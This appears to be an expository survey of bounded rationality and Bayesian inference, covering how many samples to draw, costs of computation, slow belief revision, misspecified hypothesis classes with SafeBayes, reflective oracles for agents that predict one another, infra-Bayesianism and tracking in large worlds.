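The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If an agent draws k samples, has average accuracy a, and takes as long to act as to draw T samples, it earns (2a − 1)/(T + k) per unit of time. Drawing one sample earns more than drawing three as long as T is below 9, close to the threshold of 10 that Vul and colleagues give. If a sample takes one second and acting takes 4 seconds, even exact inference earns more than drawing one sample only if it takes less than 3.5 seconds.

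If mistakes carry no penalty, the agent earns a/(T + k), and random guessing is best when T is below 3 (Vul and colleagues say 2). Vul and colleagues reach similar conclusions for choices among up to 32 options, and for agents that stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead. The best number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, as people's reaction times do.

For estimates on a continuous scale, extra samples help most when the task is moderately difficult. Vul and colleagues compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim helps from across the room, but makes little difference if the bin is just below your hand or if you are throwing from the top of a skyscraper to a bin at its foot.

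If people choose their number of samples sensibly, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies of repeated choices between two uncertain rewards. In such experiments, when one option pays 70 per cent of the time, people often choose it about 70 per cent of the time, as an agent with one sample would, although always choosing it would earn more. The estimated number of samples was higher in studies where people had more to gain, with a correlation of 0.61. However, the researchers inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the better option, so any other effect of higher rewards on accuracy would also look like extra sampling.

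The calculation also assumes that people can draw correct samples with a fixed amount of computation. The psychologist Isaac Davis objects that producing one sample often takes as much computation as exact inference. For example, *rejection sampling* simulates a situation repeatedly until the result matches the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, this takes a million simulations on average. The hardness results for medical diagnosis networks show that a general shortcut is unlikely.

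Icard points out that Vul and colleagues compare sampling only with more or less sampling, and that a different method may be better. Suppose an agent must estimate a hidden quantity from a noisy reading x, and both the quantity and the noise follow bell curves. The Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the reading, so it has the form a + bx. After about 100,000 trials, an agent that learned a and b by trial and error did as well as the exact Bayesian. A faster learner did reasonably well after ten trials but never reached the optimum. An agent that can easily get enough practice therefore doesn't need to represent the prior or draw samples from it. These objections don't undermine the calculation of how many samples to draw, but that calculation doesn't show that people should sample at all.

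### Choosing how much to compute

*Metareasoning* is deciding how much to think about a problem. According to Horvitz, the value of computation is how much a better answer improves a decision, minus what is lost in getting it. One example is a computer system in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing problems. More simulation makes the estimated probability of a disease more precise, but the patient may get worse in the meantime.

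Suppose, for example, an answer after t minutes of simulation would be worth 1 − 2^(−t) without any delay, and each minute of delay reduces its value by 10 per cent. The net value is 0.45 after one minute, 0.61 after two, 0.64 after three and 0.62 after four. The system should therefore stop after about three minutes, even though its estimate would keep improving.

A change in urgency can also change which method is best. Suppose a rougher method produces an answer worth 0.6 after one minute and then stops improving. If an answer loses 10 per cent of its value each minute, the rough method's net value is 0.54, so simulation is better. If the patient becomes short of oxygen and the loss rises to 40 per cent a minute, the rough method is better, because it is worth 0.36 and simulation at most 0.31. In a still more urgent case, a stored default rule may be better than either.

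Horvitz uses the term *bounded optimality* for choosing the available method, or sequence of methods, with the highest net value, whereas Russell and Subramanian apply it to whole programs. Making this choice also takes time, because the agent has to work out when to stop, and working out how long to spend on that question would take more time. Horvitz accepts that experience or a rule of thumb has to set a limit at some point.

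In Icard's simulations, a crude rule for choosing how many samples to draw did better than always drawing the same number. In each of 100,000 rounds, agents faced a random decision with rewards of up to 100 points and a deduction per sample that averaged 1.5 points. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, those that drew two or three did best, with an average score of 67.4. Another agent drew one sample if the deduction was above 2.5 points, 15 if it was below 0.5, and an intermediate number otherwise. It averaged 68.5, even though it lost the equivalent of one more sample's deduction for making this choice.

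This agent set its number of samples in advance. Agents that decide while sampling when to stop can also do better than those with a fixed number, but Vul and colleagues calculated that the advantage was slight and appeared mainly when each sample took little time. Icard's agent gained more by adjusting to differences between problems. However, Icard wrote its rule knowing how the problems would differ, which a real agent would have to learn.

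### Why people revise their beliefs slowly

Experiments have long found that people revise their beliefs less than Bayes's theorem requires. In a typical experiment, participants know that one bag contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue. They watch someone draw chips from one of the bags, and after each draw they report the probability that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag.

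Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, explain this caution as a response to the cost of changing beliefs. They assume that an agent picks the new beliefs q that minimise

KL error of the exact posterior + λ × KL error of the old beliefs,

where both errors treat q as the true distribution. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises large changes, with λ setting the price of each unit of change. The solution is

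new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the new evidence)^(1/(1 + λ)).

If there is no penalty for changing beliefs, λ is zero and the rule is Bayes's theorem. If λ is 1, the agent gives the evidence half its proper weight but still gives its old beliefs their full weight. Suppose one bag has 70 per cent red chips and the other has 30 per cent. After one red chip, the exact probability of the mostly red bag is 70 per cent, while an agent that gives evidence a weight of 0.47 estimates 60 per cent. After three red chips, the figures are 93 and 77 per cent.

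Across results from eight papers, Zhu and colleagues found an average weight of 0.47 on new evidence and 0.90 on prior beliefs. When they reanalysed the data from four papers, the weights were 0.33 and 0.95. People therefore neglect new evidence much more than their prior beliefs, as the theory predicts, although 0.90 is significantly below the predicted value of 1. People also gave less weight to evidence when it was more informative, which the theory predicts if an agent has a fixed amount of resources for each update.

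In other experiments, children's answers became more Bayesian with age. The model reproduces this trend if computation takes less effort as children grow up, but Zhu and colleagues chose that assumption themselves, so the match is weak evidence. People might also revise their beliefs slowly because they misjudge how strong the evidence is or doubt the experimenter's description of the bags. An experiment that made computation harder while leaving the evidence unchanged would be a better test.

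The theory also measures mental work by the size of the change in belief, which is questionable because the two can differ greatly. A long calculation may confirm what someone already thought, and one glance at the chips in the bag would settle the question. The theory describes slow revision well, but the evidence does not yet show that computation is the cause.

### Does the Bayesian ideal apply to limited thinkers?

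Becoming more coherent can reduce a person's betting losses, but coherence alone can't determine how to use limited thinking time. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* cites Staffel and De Bona for the view that people who cannot be perfectly coherent should be as coherent as possible. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 would pay $1.20 for two bets that return exactly $1 between them. Reducing both probabilities to 0.55 halves the certain loss. But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still give rain a probability of 0.99 on a dry day.

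Icard considers an agent rational to the extent that its method achieves a high expected reward after a deduction for the computation it uses, and does not assume that limited agents should approximate the Bayesian ideal. *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (Icard, 2018) examines when Bayesian agents would meet this standard. In an earlier paper, Icard conjectures that approximate Bayesian methods will often do well when an agent faces many different problems, because they can generalise from little data. If so, whether a limited agent should approximate the ideal depends on its environment and has to be shown case by case.

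Thorstad argues that standards of rationality should take account of our limits. Nobody can be required to do a calculation beyond their abilities, just as nobody can be required to lift a five-ton boulder. A calculation someone can do may still not be worth the effort, like walking from Oxford to London when there is a train. Simple rules can also predict better than complicated ones, by not fitting accidental features of the data. On this view, whether a rule is rational depends on how well it works in the situations where people use it, so failing a laboratory puzzle is not enough to show that it is irrational.

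This can mean that ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible standards, or that there is only one standard, which includes our limits. Thorstad leans towards the second but leaves the first open. The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that bounded standards depend on convention, because many sets of simplified rules may be equally good. Thorstad replies that a limited thinker can aim at accurate beliefs, or at whatever has the most value, without relying on convention.

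Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that successful sampling models would not show that people are rational in the Bayesian sense. In one such model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by imagining the outcome a few times. A later experiment found that people sometimes think a tower is more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than it is to fall at all, even though the first outcome can't happen without the second.

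Someone who judges from a small sample of imagined outcomes can predict that two things will happen together and also that one of them won't happen. Suppose a tower has a 60 per cent chance of falling, and a 50 per cent chance of falling with the red bricks in front. Someone who is asked about each, and imagines one new outcome per question, will say yes to the combination and no to the fall alone 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). A probabilistic model of the mind can therefore make errors, and Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, reject the common assumption that such a model is automatically rational or optimal.

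One possible defence of people who judge from a few samples is that they make the best use of limited resources. Levy answers that this changes the question from what the evidence supports to what serves a person's goals. Levy is right that the two questions differ, but both can be answered. In the two-way choice, someone who takes one sample and picks the option whose probability is only 0.3 has made a choice that the evidence doesn't support, though taking one sample per choice may still earn them the most per minute. Thorstad allows a belief and the process that led to it to be judged separately in this way.

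### Changing the representation

These arguments mostly take the thinker's model of the problem as given. Davis argues that people also choose how to represent uncertainty, and that the best method of calculation depends on this choice. In Davis's example, an observer watches someone walk through a shop and predicts their next step. The observer could memorise how often each step follows each possible path, or model the shopper's goals, such as buying the ingredients for a recipe.

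An observer who has memorised frequencies can make a forecast with a single lookup. But if each of the last five steps could have gone in four directions, the observer has to store 1,024 paths for one shop, and they don't help in another. A model of the shopper's goals needs less memory, and what the observer learns about the shopper's tastes in the shop also helps at an airport. However, forecasting with this model takes more computation. With ten ingredients and three possible values for each, exact inference has to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

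Rejection sampling may be faster than exact inference. If the model gives the observed path a probability of one in 1,000, a single correct sample takes about 1,000 simulations. Each simulation makes 16 random choices, ten of goals and six of steps, so the total is about 16,000. If the path's probability is one in a million, the total rises to about 16 million, and exact inference is better. With only two ingredients, exact inference has nine combinations to consider. Sampling therefore tends to be the better method for richer models, unless the evidence is surprising enough to favour exact inference.

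Davis proposes choosing the representation and the algorithm together, to get the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for the resources used, over all the tasks a person may face. Those resources include memory and the data needed to learn the model, which most work on sampling leaves out. Davis does not work out a complete theory, and compares the two algorithms without accounting for the difference in what they produce, since exact inference gives the whole distribution while sampling gives one draw. But the example shows that someone can avoid a difficult inference by adopting a different model, as well as by approximating the answer. When the same few situations keep recurring, the better model may be one that doesn't represent their causes.

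## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

An observer who follows gliders across the Game of Life, without applying the rule to every cell, uses hypotheses that are all false in detail. Statisticians call a hypothesis class *misspecified* if it does not contain the true environment, and a forecaster much smaller than its world can hardly avoid using such a class. The log(1/w) bound still holds, but even the best hypothesis in the class is wrong.

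### Settling on the nearest hypothesis

Suppose a coin is fair, but the forecaster considers only biases of 0.4 and 0.7, with equal prior weights. The KL error is 0.029 bits per toss for 0.4 and 0.126 for 0.7, so each toss adds an average of 0.096 bits of evidence for 0.4. After 1,000 tosses, the forecaster is almost certain of 0.4. The forecaster keeps losing 0.029 bits per toss compared with someone who knows that the coin is fair, or about 29,000 bits over a million tosses.

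Learning has made these forecasts worse. The opening forecast was 0.55, with a KL error of only 0.007 bits. Weights of two-thirds and one-third would have given exactly 0.5. But Bayesian updating assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, so as data accumulate, it removes the averaging that made the forecasts good.

Misspecification also slows learning. After 100 tosses of the fair coin, there is still a 14 per cent chance that the evidence favours 0.7. If the bias were 0.4, that chance would be about 0.1 per cent.

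Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to a limited set of hypotheses, which depends on the hypothesis class and the true process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL error, even in very large classes.

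Berk also showed that belief need not settle within that set. If the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, a fair coin is equally far from both. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 37 per cent chance that heads and tails differ by ten or more. The forecaster then favours one hypothesis by at least a million to one, although both are equally bad. Later tosses will eventually reverse those odds.

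### Updating more slowly

A Bayesian agent can also favor bad hypotheses for a long time when a much better one is available. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrates this with regression, which predicts a quantity y from other quantities. In the paper's simplest example, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. After tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree up to 50, all of which wrongly assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, but they include the correct curve, a flat line at zero.

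After 100 observations, the Bayesian forecast was a wiggly curve that fitted the noise, even though the exact points lie on the correct curve and should have made it easier to find. In a related experiment, 4 of 50 possible variables helped to predict y. Grünwald and van Ommen report in a longer version from 2014 that, over the first 100 observations, the average squared error of ordinary Bayesian updating was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The forecasts were also overconfident. With 100 possible variables, they needed far more data to recover, but the extra variables did no harm when the noise assumption was true.

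The log(1/w) bound does not prevent this, because it limits the mixture's log loss, not its squared error. Complicated curves can agree at zero, where the exact points are, and disagree elsewhere. Their average therefore gives a narrow prediction for the exact points and a wide one for the noisy points, as it should, although no single hypothesis does this. The mixture can then have a lower log loss than the best hypothesis even when most of its weight is on bad curves. Similarly, a mixture of two hypotheses that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 can predict a fair coin better than either hypothesis alone.

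Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to update more slowly. As in Zhu and colleagues' model of human belief revision, the forecaster raises the probability of the new evidence to a power between 0 and 1, here called the *learning rate* η. Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1, and at η = 0 the forecaster learns nothing. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data:

1. Pick a list of learning rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
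2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, calculate the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current beliefs.
3. Use the rate with the lowest total.

The random draw matters because the mixture's log loss would not reveal the problem. Suppose a forecaster puts two-thirds of its belief on a heads probability of 0.4 and one-third on 0.7. On a fair coin, the mixture loses 1 bit per toss, but a hypothesis drawn at random according to those beliefs loses 1.06 bits on average. A large gap between the two losses shows that the forecaster is relying on an average of hypotheses that disagree.

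In the polynomial example, SafeBayes set the rate at about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it predicted much better than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was false, and usually only slightly worse when it was true. A rate of 0.4 is close to the average weight people gave new evidence in the belief-revision experiments. This resemblance does not show that people update slowly to guard against false assumptions, but the SafeBayes results do show that caution can be useful even when computation is unlimited.

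Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen", and the effect was smaller when the easy points had some noise. Some evidence also comes from real data. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a version of SafeBayes to models that predict links in a network from distances in a hidden space, and the method selected a rate below 1 for every real-world network tested.

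Slower updating cannot fix every misspecified class of hypotheses, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in a supplement. In the fair-coin example, a learning rate of 0.4 only slows the accumulation of evidence for the 0.4 hypothesis, so ten bits take about 260 tosses instead of 104. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that slowed and ordinary updating settle on the same hypotheses if they settle at all. Choosing the rate can also be difficult. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that one recently proposed check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard linear model.

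A more direct remedy is to add the missing averages to the class. For the coin, this means including every bias between 0.4 and 0.7. For regression, it means including noise distributions made of any number of overlapping bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Forecasters who care only about log loss have less reason to change anything, and Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary updating for them.

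### Moving between small models

A forecaster may be unable to compute the Bayesian mixture even over the hypotheses it can describe. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey 2013, originally from 1992) analyses a forecaster that can handle only two models at a time. It forecasts with its current model, picks an alternative at random, and compares the posterior probabilities of the two on all the data so far. If the alternative is more probable, it becomes the current model. Laskey proved that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities, as the full mixture's do, if the list of models is finite, the list contains a correct model, and the search keeps returning to every model.

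If an agent mostly tries models similar to its current one, it alternates between long periods of small corrections and sudden jumps to a very different model. Laskey compares this to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies a related agent that switches models only when the alternative explains the data better by a fixed factor.

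A bounded forecaster may not be able to remember all the old data in order to test a new model on them. Laskey therefore also considered a forecaster that compares the two models only on a trial period of new observations. This version never converges, because an unlucky trial can always lead it to replace a good model with a bad one. With the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, a trial of 10 tosses selects 0.7 in 38 per cent of cases, a trial of 100 tosses in 14 per cent, and a trial of 1,000 in 0.04 per cent. Longer trials lead to fewer mistakes, but a forecaster that starts with a bad model keeps it for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

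If no model is correct, the version with full memory settles on the model with the lowest long-run log loss, as the ideal Bayesian would. The forgetful version may do better if the world changes slowly, because it can drop a model that no longer predicts well.

Fuchs and Hartmann (2024), in *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, asked when an agent who knows only some of the possible theories can still judge those theories correctly. Their condition, *empirical closure*, is that the agent knows everything its theories imply about what it could observe. An agent who meets this condition gives its theories the same relative probabilities as an ideal agent who knows every possible theory, provided both agents set their priors by the same rule.

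Under Bayes's theorem, once the priors are fixed, adding a third hypothesis does not change the odds between the other two. The condition matters because Fuchs and Hartmann's rule gives a lower prior to theories that make more specific predictions. In their example, theory A is more specific about one observable quantity, but theory B predicts another with certainty. An agent who knows about both quantities gives A a prior of 0.62. An agent who has overlooked B's certain prediction gives A a prior of only 0.40, and so wrongly ranks B above A.

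A forecaster can rank the available theories correctly and still be wrong about the world. The forecaster whose two hypotheses about the coin are both false ranks 0.4 above 0.7, as an ideal agent would, but neither value is correct. Empirical closure is also hard to satisfy with limited computing time, because working out a theory's consequences can take as long as computing distant digits of π. Fuchs and Hartmann accept that their agents are still ideal reasoners in this respect.

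### A world that contains its predictor

Misspecification is hardest to avoid when the world contains the forecaster itself, or others like it. A mixture usually takes more computation than any hypothesis it averages, so it often falls outside its own hypothesis class, as Solomonoff's original mixture and the speed priors do. If someone in the world acts on such a mixture's forecasts, computing what happens next requires computing the mixture, so the world falls outside the class too. Adding this world to the class does not help, because the mixture over the larger class is a new predictor that may fall outside the larger class.

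Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each choosing the best response to a Bayesian forecast of the others. If every player's prior gives positive weight, a grain of truth, to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict one another. Their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

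*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief about which of them the other player is using. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

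Leike and colleagues used a *reflective oracle* to get a class that contains every computable strategy. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

Such questions can lead to a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it. The solution is to let the oracle answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, here 1/2. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the random answer is allowed. Putnam's diagonal argument does not apply here, because neither output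 is less likely than the other. Logical inductors avoid a similar paradox about their own prices.

Programs with access to this oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied a proof for Bayesian players in a known repeated game.

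If the players do not know the game either, a grain of truth does not guarantee convergence. A Bayesian player may avoid an action that looks dangerous and never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues proved convergence for players who use *Thompson sampling*, which makes them explore by drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting as if it were true.

A program can approximate a reflective oracle, but as with Solomonoff's forecasts, it can never compute how close the approximation is. The construction therefore shows that predictors can consistently include one another in their hypothesis classes, but not how to build such a predictor that runs in a reasonable time.

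### Predicting one's own actions

In those results, each player still treats its own strategy as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, removed this separation. Their agents' hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, so the agent forecasts its own actions as well as its observations. They adapted reflective oracles to this setting and also proposed an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*:

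| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Question a program can ask | Does a given program output 1 with probability above p? | Does the universal mixture give a certain next bit a probability above p? |
| Programs that never produce an answer | The oracle assigns their probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | They add nothing to the forecast |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
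| Planning | Any distance ahead | A limited number of steps |

With either device, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every universe in the class, including those that contain other agents of the same kind.

An agent that predicts itself can also learn about others from its own behaviour. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so it strongly favours universes in which agents resemble one another.

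Treating its own choice as evidence about the other player's can change what an agent does. Suppose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent assigns probability q to the other player making the same choice as it does, *evidential* decision theory has it expect 3q points from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above 5/7. Supporters of *causal* decision theory object that the agent's choice has no effect on the other player, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view, but the advantage for forecasting doesn't depend on that dispute, because if two agents really are similar, each one's behaviour is good evidence about the other's.

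### Leaving part of the world open

A forecaster can also avoid false hypotheses by making them less specific. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open, including what other predictors do. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

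Suppose an agent assumes only that the probability of heads on each toss is between 0.4 and 0.7, and may change from toss to toss. A fair coin fits this assumption. A ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is heads is then worth at least 40 cents on average, and the agent pays no more than that. It cannot lose money on average, even if an opponent picks the probability from that range before each toss. A forecaster who is sure that the coin is fair would pay up to 50 cents, and at that price would lose an average of 10 cents per ticket if the opponent always picked 0.4.

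The drawback of this security is that the agent turns down good bets. If the coin is fair, an agent that refuses a ticket at 45 cents gives up an average gain of 5 cents. An agent can hold many such sets as hypotheses and learn which ones fit. If no early mistake is irreversible, its long-run guarantee is roughly the best reward that any policy could secure against everything in a set that contains the truth. This guarantee is weak if the only set that contains the truth is very broad.

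Updating is also more complicated. If the agent applied Bayes's theorem to each distribution and then recomputed the worst case, it might abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel's agents therefore also track the reward they would have expected had events gone differently.

Sets matter more to an agent that has to act in a world that may respond to its actions than to one that only makes forecasts. In this example, the forecast with the lowest worst-case log loss is 0.5, which an ordinary fair-coin hypothesis would also give.

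### Tracking instead of converging

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis*, proposed in 2024, is that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent could not represent the best solution even with unlimited data. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, because the world contains other agents whose computers will improve too. On this view, a forecaster should keep adjusting a small model to the part of the world it currently faces, which they call *tracking*, rather than look for one model that is right everywhere.

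Suppose a coin's probability of heads switches between 0.8 and 0.2 every 1,000 tosses. A forecaster whose hypotheses are all fixed biases ends up giving heads a probability near 0.5 and loses about one bit per toss. Another forecaster estimates the bias from only the last 50 tosses. It does badly for a short time after each change, but its average loss is about 0.76 bits, close to the 0.72 bits of someone who always knows the current bias. Relying on recent tosses can also help in a fixed world. If the bias depended on which of many rooms the forecaster was in, and it could not remember them all, the bias would seem to change over time.

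A forecaster that tracks changing conditions does not converge, even when conditions stay the same. If the coin's bias never changed, the forecaster with a memory of 50 tosses would keep losing about 0.014 extra bits per toss through chance variation in its estimate, while the extra loss of a forecaster that counted every toss would shrink towards zero. A tracker also forgets what it learned about earlier conditions and has to relearn it when they return. The right memory length depends on how quickly conditions change, and if that rate varies, the forecaster has to track it too.
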